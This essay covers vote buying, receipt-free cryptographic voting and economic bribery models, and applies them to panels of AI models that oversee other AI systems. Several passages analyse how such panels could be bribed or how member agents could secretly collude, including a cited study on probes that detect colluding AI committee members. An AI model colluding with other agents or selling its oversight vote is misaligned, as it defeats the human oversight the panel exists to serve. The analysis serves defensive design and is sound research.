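# Vote-Buying and AI Oversight: When Checkable Decisions Can Be Bought

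## Why a buyer needs proof of the decision

Vote buying is the exchange of money, goods or favours for a particular vote. Someone who takes money to vote one way can still vote the other, so a buyer who cannot find out how the seller voted has little reason to pay. Secret ballots discourage bribery by hiding the vote from the buyer.

Judges, legislators and committee members also make decisions that an outsider might pay for, and in principle so do artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several AI models can form an oversight panel that reviews or votes on another AI system's actions or outputs. There are good reasons to let anyone check how such a panel decides, but evidence that convinces the public of how a member voted will also convince someone who has offered to pay for that vote.

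The decider is whoever makes the decision, and the buyer is a third party who offers a reward for a particular decision and has no legitimate authority over it. The buyer wants a receipt, which is evidence that convinces the buyer how the decider decided, whether the decider hands it over or anyone can find it. Cryptographers use the word in this sense. In *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994) pointed out that every earlier verifiable election protocol let voters carry away such evidence if they wished. Those protocols removed the plausible deniability that a voting booth gives, which made vote buying and coercion practical again.

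A receipt can be very small. In *Accord* (2026), a scheme for settling disputes on the Solana blockchain, each juror first publishes a scrambled version of the vote, computed from the vote and a secret number, and reveals the vote later. Onlookers learn nothing from the scrambled version, but a juror can prove the vote to a buyer by sharing it along with the secret number. The buyer can then repeat the computation and compare the result with the public record.

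### Ballots that a buyer could read

British parliamentary voters declared their choices aloud to a poll clerk until 1872, so a buyer could check a vote by listening. Paper ballots did not at first make votes much harder to check. In most of the United States, the parties printed their own ballots, or tickets, often in bright colours, and each voter held one out in front of a crowd. According to the University of Virginia's *How the Other Half (plus) Voted*, party agents at the polls sometimes wrote down who had cast which ticket, and in some places election officials recorded this with a code beside each voter's name.

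Voting in English towns was no more secret. *Ballot papers and the practice of elections* (Crook and Crook, 2015) quotes an observer of an 1834 election in a London parish who knew which party had won from the colour of the papers going in. Under the Municipal Corporations Act of 1835, borough voters signed their voting papers. For six months afterwards any burgess could inspect the papers for a shilling, which gave vote-buyers an inexpensive way to confirm how someone had voted.

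Reformers first tried to make the tickets look alike. Maine banned coloured tickets in 1831 and France in 1848, and the parties then distinguished theirs by shade of white, paper thickness and typeface. California went further in the 1870s and prescribed the ticket's size and how it was folded. But the parties still printed the tickets, and a voter could show his if he wanted to.

The Australian colonies removed the proof of how a person voted by printing the ballots themselves. Victoria's law received assent on 19 March 1856 and South Australia's on 2 April, according to the Museum of Australian Democracy's *Electoral Act 1856 (Vic)*. The National Museum of Australia's *Secret ballot introduced* describes the system, which Henry Chapman, a lawyer in the Victorian legislature, had worked out. The government prints one paper with every candidate's name, its own officials hand the paper out,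 and the voter strikes out the names he does not want. The Centre of Democracy's *South Australia introduced the secret ballot* explains that South Australia also left its papers unnumbered so that nobody could match a vote to a name on the roll. Britain adopted the system in 1872. Louisville and Massachusetts followed in 1888, and by 1892 about three-quarters of the American states used it.

The main question in the British debate was whether secrecy should be a right or a duty. W. E. Forster, the minister in charge of the bill, argued in April 1872 that under the ballot a briber "would not know he had obtained that for which he had offered money", according to Hansard, the official report of parliamentary debates. He said the law must make it hard for voters to prove their votes even if they wished to, since anyone who now pressed a man to vote a certain way would otherwise press him to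 prove it. Vernon Harcourt, from Forster's own side of the House, objected that a free voter should be able to vote openly or secretly as he pleased, and that Parliament should imprison the intimidator and not the person intimidated. Harcourt's point about punishment is fair, but it does not answer Forster's argument about proof. If voters may choose to show their ballot papers, a buyer can make showing them a condition of payment, and can also learn something from a refusal. The Representation of the People Act 1983, in its *Part I Parliamentary and Local Government Franchise and its Exercise* (2021), places the duty on people other than the voter by forbidding anyone to induce a voter to display a marked ballot paper.

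Under the new system, buyers looked for other ways to confirm how a bribed voter had voted. In the "Tasmanian dodge", which Crook and Crook describe, a bribed voter dropped a dummy paper into the box and carried the official blank out to the buyer. The buyer marked it and gave it to the next bribed voter, who cast it and brought out another blank. The buyer never saw a vote go into the box, but the fresh blank was good evidence that the marked paper had gone in. The trick depended on unnumbered papers, which also protected South Australians from having their votes traced. Britain used numbered papers with counterfoils instead. Bribery did not stop at once. Petitions against election results rose markedly after the British general election of 1880, and Parliament passed a stronger Corrupt Practices Act in 1883.

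### Bribery, coercion, persuasion and collusion

People often confuse several ways of influencing a decision, not all of which depend on proof of how someone decided. Bribery offers a reward for deciding a certain way. Coercion threatens a loss for deciding otherwise, and was probably the larger problem in the nineteenth century. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006), which studies Chile before and after it introduced the secret ballot in 1958, argues that employers usually controlled their workers' votes and supplied them to politicians in return for money, favours or policies. In its model, a landlord who cannot watch his labourers all day pays them somewhat more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they will work to keep their jobs. The threat of dismissal can then secure their votes too, for less than they would have charged for the votes alone. A coercer needs proof as much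 as a briber does, because a landlord who cannot tell which labourers defied him can only punish all of them or none.

Unlike a buyer, someone who persuades a decider needs no proof of the decision, because a decider who is convinced will decide that way even in private. Secrecy therefore does not protect against bad arguments or false evidence. This limit matters for AI models because an outsider may be able to mislead them with well-chosen text, without paying anybody.

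Collusion is coordination among deciders, or between a decider and those it judges, against the purpose of the institution. It doesn't require an outside buyer. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) studies committees of AI agents and has a model judge whether a member is secretly coordinating with others to push a pre-agreed option instead of evaluating the options on their merits. In one of its scenarios, two members collude because of pressure from a governor's office and $12 million in possible vendor liability, not for a fee. Colluders still have a use for proof of each other's decisions, since each may doubt that the others will keep the bargain. In *Accord*, the same disclosure would satisfy either a buyer or a co-conspirator.

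### Who receives the proof

The word "verifiable" doesn't specify who can check a decision or what they can check. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) uses "individual verifiability" for a voter's ability to check that the system has collected their ballot. Universal verifiability means that anyone can check that the announced result follows from the votes cast, which is a fact about the total and not about any one person's choice. The crude way to provide it is to put names on the ballots, but that also gives every buyer proof of how each person voted. Cryptographers have spent decades working on ways to prove the total without revealing who cast which vote.

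An appointed checker is an option between the two. British ballot papers are numbered, and officials keep a list that links each number to a voter. The Home Secretary told the Commons in 1951 that the sealed records could be opened only by order of the House or a court, and that officials destroyed those from parliamentary elections after a year (Hansard, 1951). This lets a court find an impersonator's vote, remove it and correct the count.

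Ireland inherited this system but later gave it up. The Law Commission's research paper *Manner of Voting at UK Elections* (2025) recounts how the Irish Supreme Court, by a bare majority in 1972, ruled that the constitutional right to a secret ballot bars anyone, including a court, from tracing a vote. The Chief Justice reasoned that the secret belonged to the voter. After the ruling, a court that found enough impersonation to change the outcome could no longer correct the result and could only order a new poll, and Irish law came to rely on stricter identity checks at the polling station. Neither country's system normally gives a buyer proof of how someone voted, and the British one does so only if a court or an official leaks it.

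### The smallest bribe that works

A short calculation shows how much the buyer's evidence is worth. Let c be what it costs a decider, in money or conscience, to go against their own judgement, and let b be the promised payment. Let q₁ be the chance of being paid after complying, and q₀ the chance of being paid after defying the buyer. A decider who complies can expect b × q₁, less the cost c. One who defies can expect b × q₀ and bears no cost. Complying is worthwhile only if

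b(q₁ − q₀) ≥ c,

so the smallest bribe that works is c/(q₁ − q₀). Everything depends on the gap between the two chances. Suppose c is 10:

| What the buyer can find out | q₁ | q₀ | Smallest promise | Average payment to a decider who complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote, without error | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| One vote in five, without error | 0.2 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Weak hints about every vote | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50 | 30 |
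| Nothing | any | same as q₁ | no bribe works | – |

In the two middle rows, the gap is 0.2 and the buyer must promise 50. Yet the buyer with rare but reliable evidence pays no more on average than the buyer who sees everything, because most of the promised payments never come due. Errors make bribery expensive because the buyer ends up rewarding people who defied. So an occasional leak can be nearly as useful to a buyer as full publication, provided deciders believe the promise and do not mind the gamble. The same arithmetic applies to coercion if b is the threatened loss and the two chances are those of escaping it.

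Hiding the individual votes does not always remove the gap, because a buyer who sees only the result can still promise to pay every voter if the decision goes the buyer's way. The gap is then the chance that the decider's vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the result given how the others voted. In a large electorate that chance is close to zero. On a panel of three, if each of the other two members is equally likely to vote either way, they split half the time, so the gap is one half and a bribe of 20 is enough.

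*B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a measure of privacy for votes weighted by holdings of a cryptocurrency token. The measure is the total a buyer must pay to get a desired result with a given probability, when the buyer sees only what the organisers publish. Bribery is cheapest when they publish every ballot and most expensive when they publish only the winner, but publishing only the winner also hides the margin and the turnout, which people need to trust the result.

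The two chances are also the decider's own estimates, which can be wrong. A landowner doesn't need proof of how his tenants voted if they believe he can find out. Australian and British writers on elections have worried less about actual breaches of the numbered British ballot than about voters who suspect that their votes can be traced. On the eve of the Second World War, British Labour Party polling cards in rural areas still carried a reminder that the ballot was secret.

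The formula simplifies by leaving out trust, repeated dealing and gratitude. A decider may doubt that the buyer will pay, since courts will not enforce the bargain. A party that returns at every election can reward or drop a whole street according to its vote totals. Money paid before the vote makes both chances equal to one, so it has no influence under the formula, yet politicians have long thought it worthwhile to buy voters drinks. The zero in the last row means that a decider motivated only by money will not deliver, but some deciders have other motives.

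### Carrying the question over to AI

Applying the condition to an AI system requires specifying what a buyer could check. This might be the system's action, its vote on an oversight panel, or its reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each could widen the gap between q₁ and q₀ by a different amount if a buyer saw it.

It is less clear who would receive the payment. If it is the model itself, the buyer must offer something the model's training has led it to pursue, and c is the resistance that training has given it to deciding against its own judgement. We can't estimate the size of either from the history of elections. The payment might instead go to the operator who runs the model and writes its instructions, or to the company that owns it. The model is then an instrument, and the bribe is an ordinary bribe to a person or firm, who can use a public record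 of the model's vote to prove delivery. The payee might also be another model that trades favours with the first, which is close to collusion. The argument from the polling booth applies most directly when people take the money, and is an analogy from human voters when the model itself is the seller.

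## Cryptographic voting: checking the count without proving the vote

Officials can let anyone check the count in an online election by posting every ballot, in encrypted form, on a public bulletin board from which nobody can delete anything. To get a result, they can shuffle and re-encrypt the ballots several times before decrypting them, so that nobody can trace a decrypted vote to a voter. Or they can use a kind of encryption that lets them add up the ballots without decrypting them, and then decrypt only the total. Either way, they publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they did this correctly and reveals nothing else. Anyone can check the proof, which provides universal verifiability without linking voters to their votes.

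### Why the first protocols produced receipts

An encrypted vote must include a random number. Without one, every encrypted vote for Jones would look the same, and anyone could encrypt each candidate's name and search the board for matches. So the voter's computer picks a fresh random number r and posts Enc(vote, r). Strangers cannot read the ballot, but a buyer can open it if the voter hands over r, just as a buyer could check a juror's vote in *Accord* if the juror handed over the secret number. No other vote could have produced the same ballot, so the proof is conclusive. Programming the computer to erase r does not help, because a voter who means to sell will use a computer that keeps it.

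Tuinstra and Benaloh noted that the same defect exists in all the more general protocols for collective computation, in which several parties with private inputs compute a public function of those inputs, such as a total or a majority. Each party's messages are determined by its input and its random numbers, so a party that discloses both lets a buyer recompute its messages. A committee that computed its verdict this way would have the same problem as an electorate.

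Tuinstra and Benaloh's remedy relied on a physical voting booth. An authority prepared a pair of encrypted ballots for each voter, one "yes" and one "no" in random order, and proved to everyone that the pair was properly formed. The voter learned which was which only inside the booth. They also offered a version that divided the work among several authorities. In *Efficient Receipt-Free Voting Based on Homomorphic Encryption* (2000), Hirt and Sako showed that this version, which people had believed to be receipt-free for six years, was not. Their replacement needed a secret one-way channel from the authorities to each voter.

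### Receipt-freeness and coercion resistance

Mistakes like this are one reason cryptographers define receipt-freeness as a game. Suppose a buyer wants a vote for A and the voter prefers B. In the version that Finogina, Herranz and Rønne, in *Expanding the Toolbox*, published in 2024, one of two things happens, and the buyer does not know which:

1. The voter votes for A, using any program they like to collect evidence, and gives the buyer everything it collected.
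2. The voter votes for B and gives the buyer a forged record of a vote for A.

The buyer sees the record and the encrypted ballot, knows that the voter prefers B, and has to decide whether to believe the record. The scheme is receipt-free if voters have a method of forgery that works whatever program a seller might use to collect evidence. The measure of success is the buyer's advantage:

|Pr(buyer believes the record, given a vote for A) − Pr(buyer believes the record, given a vote for B)|.

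A scheme passes if the advantage is negligible, meaning it shrinks extremely fast as the encryption keys get longer. If the buyer pays whenever they believe the record, the two probabilities are the q₁ and q₀ of the bribery condition, and the advantage is the gap between them. For a cost c of 10 and an advantage of one in a billion, the buyer would have to promise ten billion.

This game covers only the casting of the vote. The tally can still reveal how people voted, most obviously when everyone votes the same way. A later section discusses this kind of leak.

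A coercer who reaches the voter before the vote has options that the game leaves out. Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson, who defined coercion resistance in 2005, considered a coercer who orders the voter to stay away, vote at random, or hand over the secret credentials so that the coercer can vote instead. None of these orders requires a receipt for a particular choice. Their definition therefore goes beyond receipt-freeness by requiring that the coercer be unable to tell whether the voter obeyed.

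Their solution was to let voters make fake credentials. At registration, each voter receives a secret credential over a channel that the coercer cannot tap. To vote, they post their encrypted choice and credential through an anonymous connection. A voter under pressure invents a credential that the coercer cannot tell from a real one, and either votes with it in front of the coercer or hands it over. They vote with the real one when they are alone. After the polls close, the talliers shuffle the ballots, compare the credentials with the electoral roll without decrypting them, and discard ballots without a match. Anyone can check the talliers' proofs, but nobody can tell whose ballots they discarded. The method requires a registration that nobody watches, a private moment before the polls close, and talliers who do not all collude.

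Estonia's online elections use a simpler method: people can vote again, and only their last vote counts. According to Finogina and colleagues, re-voting does not solve the problem of proof. If voters can link the ballot on the board to the one they sent, a coercer can also link them with the voter's help. If voters cannot, they must either trust somebody not to have replaced their ballot or hold a secret that prevents anyone from replacing it.

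### Which properties cannot go together

*On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes* (Chevallier-Mames, Fouque and colleagues, 2010) examines what a voting scheme can achieve with mathematics alone, without booths, special hardware or private channels. It considers elections that count the votes for each candidate and publish a list of who voted, as France does.

They proved that no such scheme can be both universally verifiable and receipt-free. Without private channels, the buyer can see everything that passes between a voter and the authorities. The voter's entry on the board depends on their identity, their vote, their random numbers and some public data. Universal verifiability requires that the entry fit only one vote, or the count would be ambiguous. So a voter can prove how they voted by disclosing their random numbers. This generalizes the problem of the reopened ballot,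 and better encryption will not remove it.

Chevallier-Mames and colleagues also show that unconditional privacy conflicts with universal verifiability unless every registered voter votes. Unconditional privacy means that nobody can ever learn more about the votes than the totals reveal, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose the board holds 100 ballots and the result is 60 to 40. An attacker with unlimited computing power can remove one ballot and work out which total would pass the public check for the other 99. Only one total can pass, and if it is 59 to 40, the removed ballot was for the winner. A check that required a ballot from every registered voter would block this attack, but a single abstainer could then stop the election. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues leave open whether even that check would be enough to secure both properties.

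The receipt theorem matters more for vote buying, because a buyer who pays today has no use for a proof that becomes available in a hundred years. The theorem allows for voting that is both verifiable and receipt-free, but only with some protection that mathematics alone cannot provide. Tuinstra and Benaloh used a booth, Hirt and Sako a secret channel, and Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson an unobserved registration. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues consider private channels unreasonable in practice, at least for an efficient scheme, but later designers have mostly accepted them.

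They also point out that not every vote needs the same properties. In a national election they would put unconditional privacy first, since it is hard to buy votes on a very large scale without detection. Receipt-freeness is more important on a company board, where large shareholders' votes are often easy to infer anyway, but someone with 40% of the shares may be tempted to buy the missing 10%. Oversight panels are also small, so they are probably more like company boards than national elections.

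### Proofs that convince one person

Voters still need to know that the system recorded their votes correctly, but a proof that also convinces a buyer could help them sell their votes. *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) describes a way to convince one person and nobody else. To convince Bob that a statement is true, the voting centre proves "either this statement is true or I know Bob's secret key". Bob has kept his key to himself, so he concludes that the statement is true. The proof wouldn't convince a buyer, even if Bob also handed over his key, because Bob could have used the key to make the proof himself.

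The construction relies on a special kind of commitment, a way to lock in a number before revealing it. The centre picks a number w and a random number r, and publishes a value that depends only on the sum w + x·r, where x is Bob's secret key. It can compute this value from Bob's public key without knowing x. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime. With the toy prime 11 and x = 3, the choice w = 5 and r = 2 gives 5 + 6 = 11, which counts as 0. The centre cannot later claim a different w, because finding another pair that fits would require knowing x. Bob does know x, so he can claim that the number was 8, with r = 1, since 8 + 3 is also 11.

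In an ordinary proof of this type, the prover has to answer a challenge it could not predict, normally a scrambled digest of everything sent so far. Here the challenge is the digest plus w. The centre commits to w before it learns the digest, so it cannot control the challenge and can answer only if the statement is true. Bob can change w afterwards, which lets him forge a proof that looks exactly like a genuine one. He chooses a challenge, writes an answer that fits it, and then adjusts w so that the digest plus w equals the challenge he chose.

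A proof can have more than one designated verifier. If several auditors split the secret key, each can trust the proof as long as their own share stays secret, but an outsider cannot rule out that they all forged it together.

The proof is useless to a buyer only if the buyer thinks Bob might have forged it. If Bob can convince the buyer that he does not know his own key, for instance because the buyer helped generate it and kept part of it, the proof becomes a receipt. Jakobsson and colleagues therefore want Bob to prove that he knows the key when he registers it, while he can communicate only with the registrar. They also consider the case where Bob is so well known for honesty that nobody thinks he would forge a proof. A buyer would then believe a proof that came from Bob, so a stronger version is needed, which encrypts the proof for him. The same would be true of an AI model known never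 to lie.

### Ballots that the voter cannot reopen

Another approach is to keep the voter from knowing all the randomness in the published ballot. Someone else adds a second random number to the ballot before it goes on the board. The vote stays the same, but the voter's r no longer reproduces the entry.

Rojjha, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-or-Cast*, build their protocol, ACE, on this idea. A vote goes through these steps:

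1. The voter splits the vote into random-looking shares, one for each tallier, which add up to the vote. They lock each share in a commitment and send it to its tallier privately.
2. Each tallier mixes a new random number into the commitment and posts the result on the board.
3. The voter chooses whether to audit or to cast. In an audit, the talliers privately disclose their random numbers, the voter checks that the posted commitments still contain the original shares, and the talliers discard the ballot. The voter then starts again with fresh numbers.
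4. If the voter casts, the talliers keep their random numbers to themselves, and the voter privately opens each share to its tallier.

The audit guards against a tallier posting something quite different. Talliers do not know in advance which ballots voters will audit, and a voter who catches a tallier cheating can publish the evidence. If voters decide whether to audit by tossing a coin, a tallier who alters one ballot has a 50% chance of going undetected, and one who alters twenty has about a one-in-a-million chance.

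One honest tallier is enough to keep a vote secret. The shares add up to the vote, so a voter can claim to have voted for anyone by lying about the honest tallier's share. If every tallier sells its random numbers, the buyer can check the claim. ACE also depends on private channels, on an election commission that sets up the system honestly, and on corrupt voters not pooling their secrets to construct a joint proof, which people already selling their votes might well do. The totals go only to one designated tallier, who publishes the winner and a proof, so the public has to trust this tallier not to leak the totals.

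Rojjha and colleagues say that receipt-freeness implies coercion resistance. Finogina and colleagues say that coercion resistance implies receipt-freeness, which is more convincing. For example, ACE posts each voter's index number beside the commitment, so a coercer who knows the number and has ordered the voter to stay at home can check whether they obeyed.

### Changing the key in secret

In 2019, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a third device, called minimal anti-collusion infrastructure (MACI). It lets voters prove which vote they sent but not that it was counted.

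Each participant registers a public key and holds the matching private key. During the vote, participants post messages on a blockchain, encrypted so that only a coordinator can read them. A message can cast a vote or replace the sender's key, and it must be signed with the sender's current key. When voting ends, the coordinator decrypts the messages in order, ignores any signed with an out-of-date key, counts the valid votes, and publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof of having followed these rules.

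Suppose a voter shows a buyer a message and proves that it contains a vote for A. If the voter had already sent a message changing their key, the coordinator will ignore the vote for A and count the one signed with the new key. The buyer sees only encrypted messages, so they cannot tell whether this happened. Selling the key is also difficult, because anyone who has the private key can take the deposit each participant leaves, and either the seller or the buyer could change the key and lock the other out.

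The coordinator cannot miscount, because the proof would fail, and cannot leave out messages, because they are on the blockchain. But the coordinator reads every vote and knows which messages counted. MACI is therefore universally verifiable whatever the coordinator does, but it is receipt-free only while the coordinator keeps this information secret. A buyer could get proof of everybody's vote from the coordinator, just as one could from the officials who keep the list matching Britain's numbered ballots to voters.

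### How a buyer can stop the voter from lying

Each of these devices gives the buyer reason to doubt the evidence, because the voter could have made it up. Finogina and colleagues show how voters can give up this ability, either because they are ordered to or because they want to sell their votes. The buyer doesn't have to be present while they vote, so one buyer can deal with many voters at once. That weakens the argument that large-scale vote buying is too conspicuous to worry about.

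Some of the examples concern the Benaloh challenge, which the Helios online voting system uses and ACE adapts. The voter's device encrypts a ballot and commits to it, and the voter then chooses whether to cast or audit it. If the voter audits it, the device reveals r, the randomness used in the encryption, and discards the ballot. If the voter casts it, r stays inside the device, so the voter has no direct receipt. Many cryptographers therefore thought that Helios was receipt-free as long as its software did not leak r.

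The weak point is that the voter can choose when to audit and which audits to mention. A blockchain removes that freedom because it keeps a permanent record in a fixed order and produces unpredictable numbers. A voter can record each encrypted ballot there before one of these numbers determines whether it is audited or cast. Someone who prepared a ballot for the wrong candidate risks having to open it in public. If the chance of an audit is p, a voter who defies the buyer gets paid only with probability 1 − p, so the gap between q₁ and q₀ is p and the smallest bribe that works is c/p. For c = 10, that bribe is 20 when p = ½ and about 11 when p = 0.9, although at p = 0.9 an obedient voter needs ten attempts on average. No single ballot gives a conclusive receipt, but the buyer can get closer to one by raising p, as long as the voter is willing to make more attempts.

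Designated-verifier proofs and fake credentials both rely on a key that the voter can use to forge, and two other kinds of tool can keep that key from the voter. Tamper-proof hardware can hold the key and never release it. Time-lock encryption, which nobody can open until a certain amount of computing has been done, can withhold the key until it is too late to forge anything. Civitas, a descendant of the fake-credential scheme and one of the most coercion-resistant designs, fails if the coercer can make the voter register a public key whose private half the voter does not know. Buterin noted in the original MACI proposal that MACI has the same weakness, because a voter whose key was inside trusted hardware from the start may be unable to sign a key change. A later section describes organisations that could use such hardware to buy votes.

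The attacks vary in strength. Some catch a disobedient voter only part of the time, and those that use time locks require the coercer to guess how fast the voter's computers are. In some modified protocols, the voting device chooses one of the mathematical constants instead of taking it from the public rules, and the three researchers know of no attack on these protocols that uses blockchains and time locks. Some of the schemes they examined did not claim to be receipt-free. ACE came later, but its audit step has the same structure as the Benaloh challenge, so a public record ought to work against it too.

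Finogina and colleagues conjecture that the difficulty is fundamental, and they expect to prove it. Suppose voters can verify that their device encrypted the right vote. A coercer who communicates with a voter throughout the process can run the same check, using the voter as a go-between. If the voter had a way to fool the coercer, a dishonest device could use it to fool the voter, and the check would be worthless. A tamper-proof token can take the coercer's place, so no scheme that lets voters check their device could resist a coercer who uses one. If they are right, a receipt-free scheme has to control which hardware the voter uses, as a polling station does by having people vote there alone.

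### Doing without a coordinator

The risk from MACI's coordinator is easier to reduce. A committee can share the decryption key, so that a set number of members must cooperate to read anything. The trade publication The Defiant describes one such protocol, Interfold, which counts votes while they are still encrypted. So far it can only add votes, because calculations that involve multiplication take too much computation. A buyer would have to corrupt enough members to use the key, but if members can be bribed in secret, the committee has the original problem on a smaller scale.

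Buterin's essay *Obfuscation* (June 2026) describes a way to do without the committee. Obfuscation encrypts a program so that anyone can run it, with ordinary inputs and outputs, without seeing how it works inside. The program could contain the key to the ballots and reveal only the result, so that no person could read any individual vote.

A 2001 result rules out perfect obfuscation, which would reveal nothing beyond a program's outputs, because having the code always reveals something more. Researchers have settled for a weaker guarantee called indistinguishability obfuscation, under which nobody can tell apart the encrypted versions of two programs that do the same thing. Buterin calls a voting system built on it almost free of trust assumptions, provided it also has a blockchain. Anyone could copy the obfuscated program, run one copy on all the ballots and another on all but one, and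 find the missing vote by subtraction, as in the proof about unconditional privacy. So the blockchain has to settle which set of ballots is final, and the program has to refuse any other.

Voters would therefore still have to trust the blockchain and the people who created the program, since whoever put the key in could have kept a copy. Obfuscation also doesn't solve the problem on the voter's side, and it might make it worse, because a buyer could give voters an obfuscated program containing a key that they can use but never see, much like tamper-proof hardware.

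Nobody can run such a system yet. The number of steps grows faster than the tenth power of the security parameter, a measure of how hard the scheme is to break. At a typical value of 100, that is more than 10²⁰ steps. Buterin's July follow-up, *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), puts the running time of the best-understood methods at longer than the lifetime of the universe. A newer method, diamond iO, is far faster but still infeasible, and it depends on mathematical assumptions that cryptographers have tested much less.

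## Economic models of paying for votes

Cryptographic proofs can show whether a buyer can get a receipt, but not how much the buyer would then have to pay. Economists work out the price by treating the deciders as players in a game and asking which promises would change their choices. If the buyer can see how everyone decided, the price is sometimes close to nothing, because the buyer can promise to pay if certain events happen, and the promises can keep those events from happening.

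### Promises that never come due

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study an outsider who cannot change the rules of a game, forbid any choice or fine anyone, and can only promise payments that depend on what the players do. In their first example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A user alone on the fast provider gets a payoff of 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. Sharing a provider halves its speed and each user's payoff. To keep the users apart, the outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one.

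| First user, second user | Payoffs without promises | Payoffs with promises |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 3, 3 | 13, 3 |
| Fast, slow | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Slow, fast | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Slow, slow | 2, 2 | 2, 12 |

With the promises in place, the first user does better on the fast provider whatever the second does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2), and the second does better on the slow one whatever the first does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). Economists call such choices dominant. The two users therefore choose different providers, so neither promise comes due and the outsider pays nothing.

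Monderer and Tennenholtz also give the general price. To make an outcome z dominant for everyone, the outsider must pay

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)],

where Uᵢ(z) is player i's payoff at z, and Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) is what player i would get by switching to x while the others stayed put. In other words, the outsider pays each player whatever that player could gain by being the only one to depart from the plan. Putting both users on the slow provider would cost 8, because each could gain 4 by moving to the fast one. Keeping them apart costs nothing, because neither gains by moving alone. An outcome with that property is a Nash equilibrium, and the formula implies that an outsider can bring about an outcome for free exactly when it is already an equilibrium.

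Committees often have bad equilibria. If everyone else is going to vote for a bad proposal, a single member gains nothing by voting against it, because one vote cannot stop it. Unanimous approval is therefore an equilibrium even if every member dislikes the proposal, and a buyer may be able to bring it about very cheaply.

The result assumes that the outsider can see what the players did and that the players trust the outsider to pay. If the players choose at random, the outsider must also see the probabilities they used, not only the resulting choices. Monderer and Tennenholtz call this "algorithm observability" and think it is realistic for an administrator who runs programs submitted by users and can read them. Someone who runs other people's AI agents might be in a similar position. A later section describes experiments with programs that read each other's code.

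Seeing the actions may still not be enough if the players have private information. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which the outsider wants a player's action to depend on a private signal. No set of payments works, because the outsider cannot tell which signal the player received. This hinders honest sponsors more than bribers, because a briber who wants an acquittal regardless of guilt needs only to see the verdict, while a sponsor who wants a judge to convict only the guilty needs to know who is guilty.

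### Bribing jurors who are paid to agree

Some blockchain systems need facts about the outside world and can get them by having people vote. One such design, SchellingCoin, rewards everyone who votes with the majority. If voters expect each other to be truthful, each earns the reward by being truthful too. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes how a buyer could take over such a vote without paying anything, and credits the idea to Andrew Miller.

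Suppose there are 21 jurors and the reward P is 10. A buyer who wants a false answer promises to pay 11 (P plus a small extra amount, epsilon) to each juror who votes falsely if the majority votes truthfully. If the majority votes falsely, the buyer owes nothing.

| Most of the others vote | Payoff for a true vote | Payoff for a false vote, no bribe | Payoff for a false vote, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
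| Truthfully | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Falsely | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A juror who expects the attack to fail earns 11 by joining it, and one who expects it to succeed earns 10 by joining and nothing by resisting. A juror whose vote would break a tie earns 10 either way. Voting falsely is therefore never worse and usually better, so all 21 jurors do it and the buyer pays nothing. They don't have to believe the attack will succeed, because the buyer has promised to pay them if it fails. Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula also gives a price of zero, since unanimous false voting was already an equilibrium before the buyer arrived.

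For the promise to be credible, the buyer must have 110, or at least appear to, because up to ten jurors could vote falsely and lose. No court will enforce a bribe, but an Ethereum contract can hold that sum and release it automatically.

The buyer must also see the votes to know whom to pay if the attack fails. A secret jury of this kind would have to hide the rewards as well as the votes, because anyone who knows the majority answer and sees that a juror received no reward can infer that the juror voted the other way.

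Buterin assumes that altruists do not dominate the jury. A mild reluctance to lie does little to prevent the attack. If the reward is 10, a juror who would give up 4 to avoid lying needs a promise of more than 14, but the larger promise still costs the buyer nothing if the attack succeeds. Once jurors expect the others to lie, only those who value honesty at more than the reward will still vote honestly. The buyer would have to actually pay those jurors or do without their votes.

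The jurors might try to coordinate against the buyer. As a group, they would earn the most if just under half of them voted falsely and collected the bribe while the rest kept the true answer in the majority. Buterin considers having each juror choose at random, with a slightly higher chance of voting truthfully. This strategy fails because a juror who gains from voting falsely some of the time gains even more from doing it every time.

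Requiring a large deposit works better. Paul Sztorc, who designed a related system called Truthcoin, proposed that jurors in the minority lose more of their deposit the closer the vote is, and their whole deposit in a near tie. With a deposit of 1,000, the buyer would have to promise each juror more than 1,010 and show that it could pay about 10,000 in total. The attack would still be free if it succeeded, but fewer people could attempt it.

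Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin has the same weakness. Miners, who add new entries to Bitcoin's record, earned 25 bitcoins at the time for working on the version that the others accepted, and nothing for working on a losing one. An attacker could have promised 25.01 to anyone who worked on a fraudulent version that lost. Bitcoin had survived anyway, and Buterin thought this might be because enough miners were altruistic to make attackers doubt that they would succeed. Its survival is some evidence that the argument leaves out something important about real deciders, but it isn't evidence that every panel will have that quality.

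### Paying only for decisive votes

A buyer can exploit most committees in a similar way, even though they do not pay members for agreeing with each other. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes can control a committee at no cost.

In Dal Bó's example, three neighbours own a green space and decide by majority whether to sell it cheaply to a developer. Suppose each would lose $10 if the sale went through. The developer offers each of them a penny for voting yes, and another $10 if that vote decides the outcome.

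| The other two neighbours | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | $0 | $0.01 |
| One votes each way | $0 | $0.01 |
| Both vote yes | −$10 | −$9.99 |

Voting yes leaves a neighbour a penny better off in every row. In the middle row the vote causes the sale, but the developer's $10 covers the loss. All three neighbours vote yes, so no single vote is pivotal, and the developer pays only three cents in bribes to get the land. If one person had owned the land, the bribe would have been at least $10. The sale goes through even if it is worth only a dollar to the developer and costs the neighbours $30 between them.

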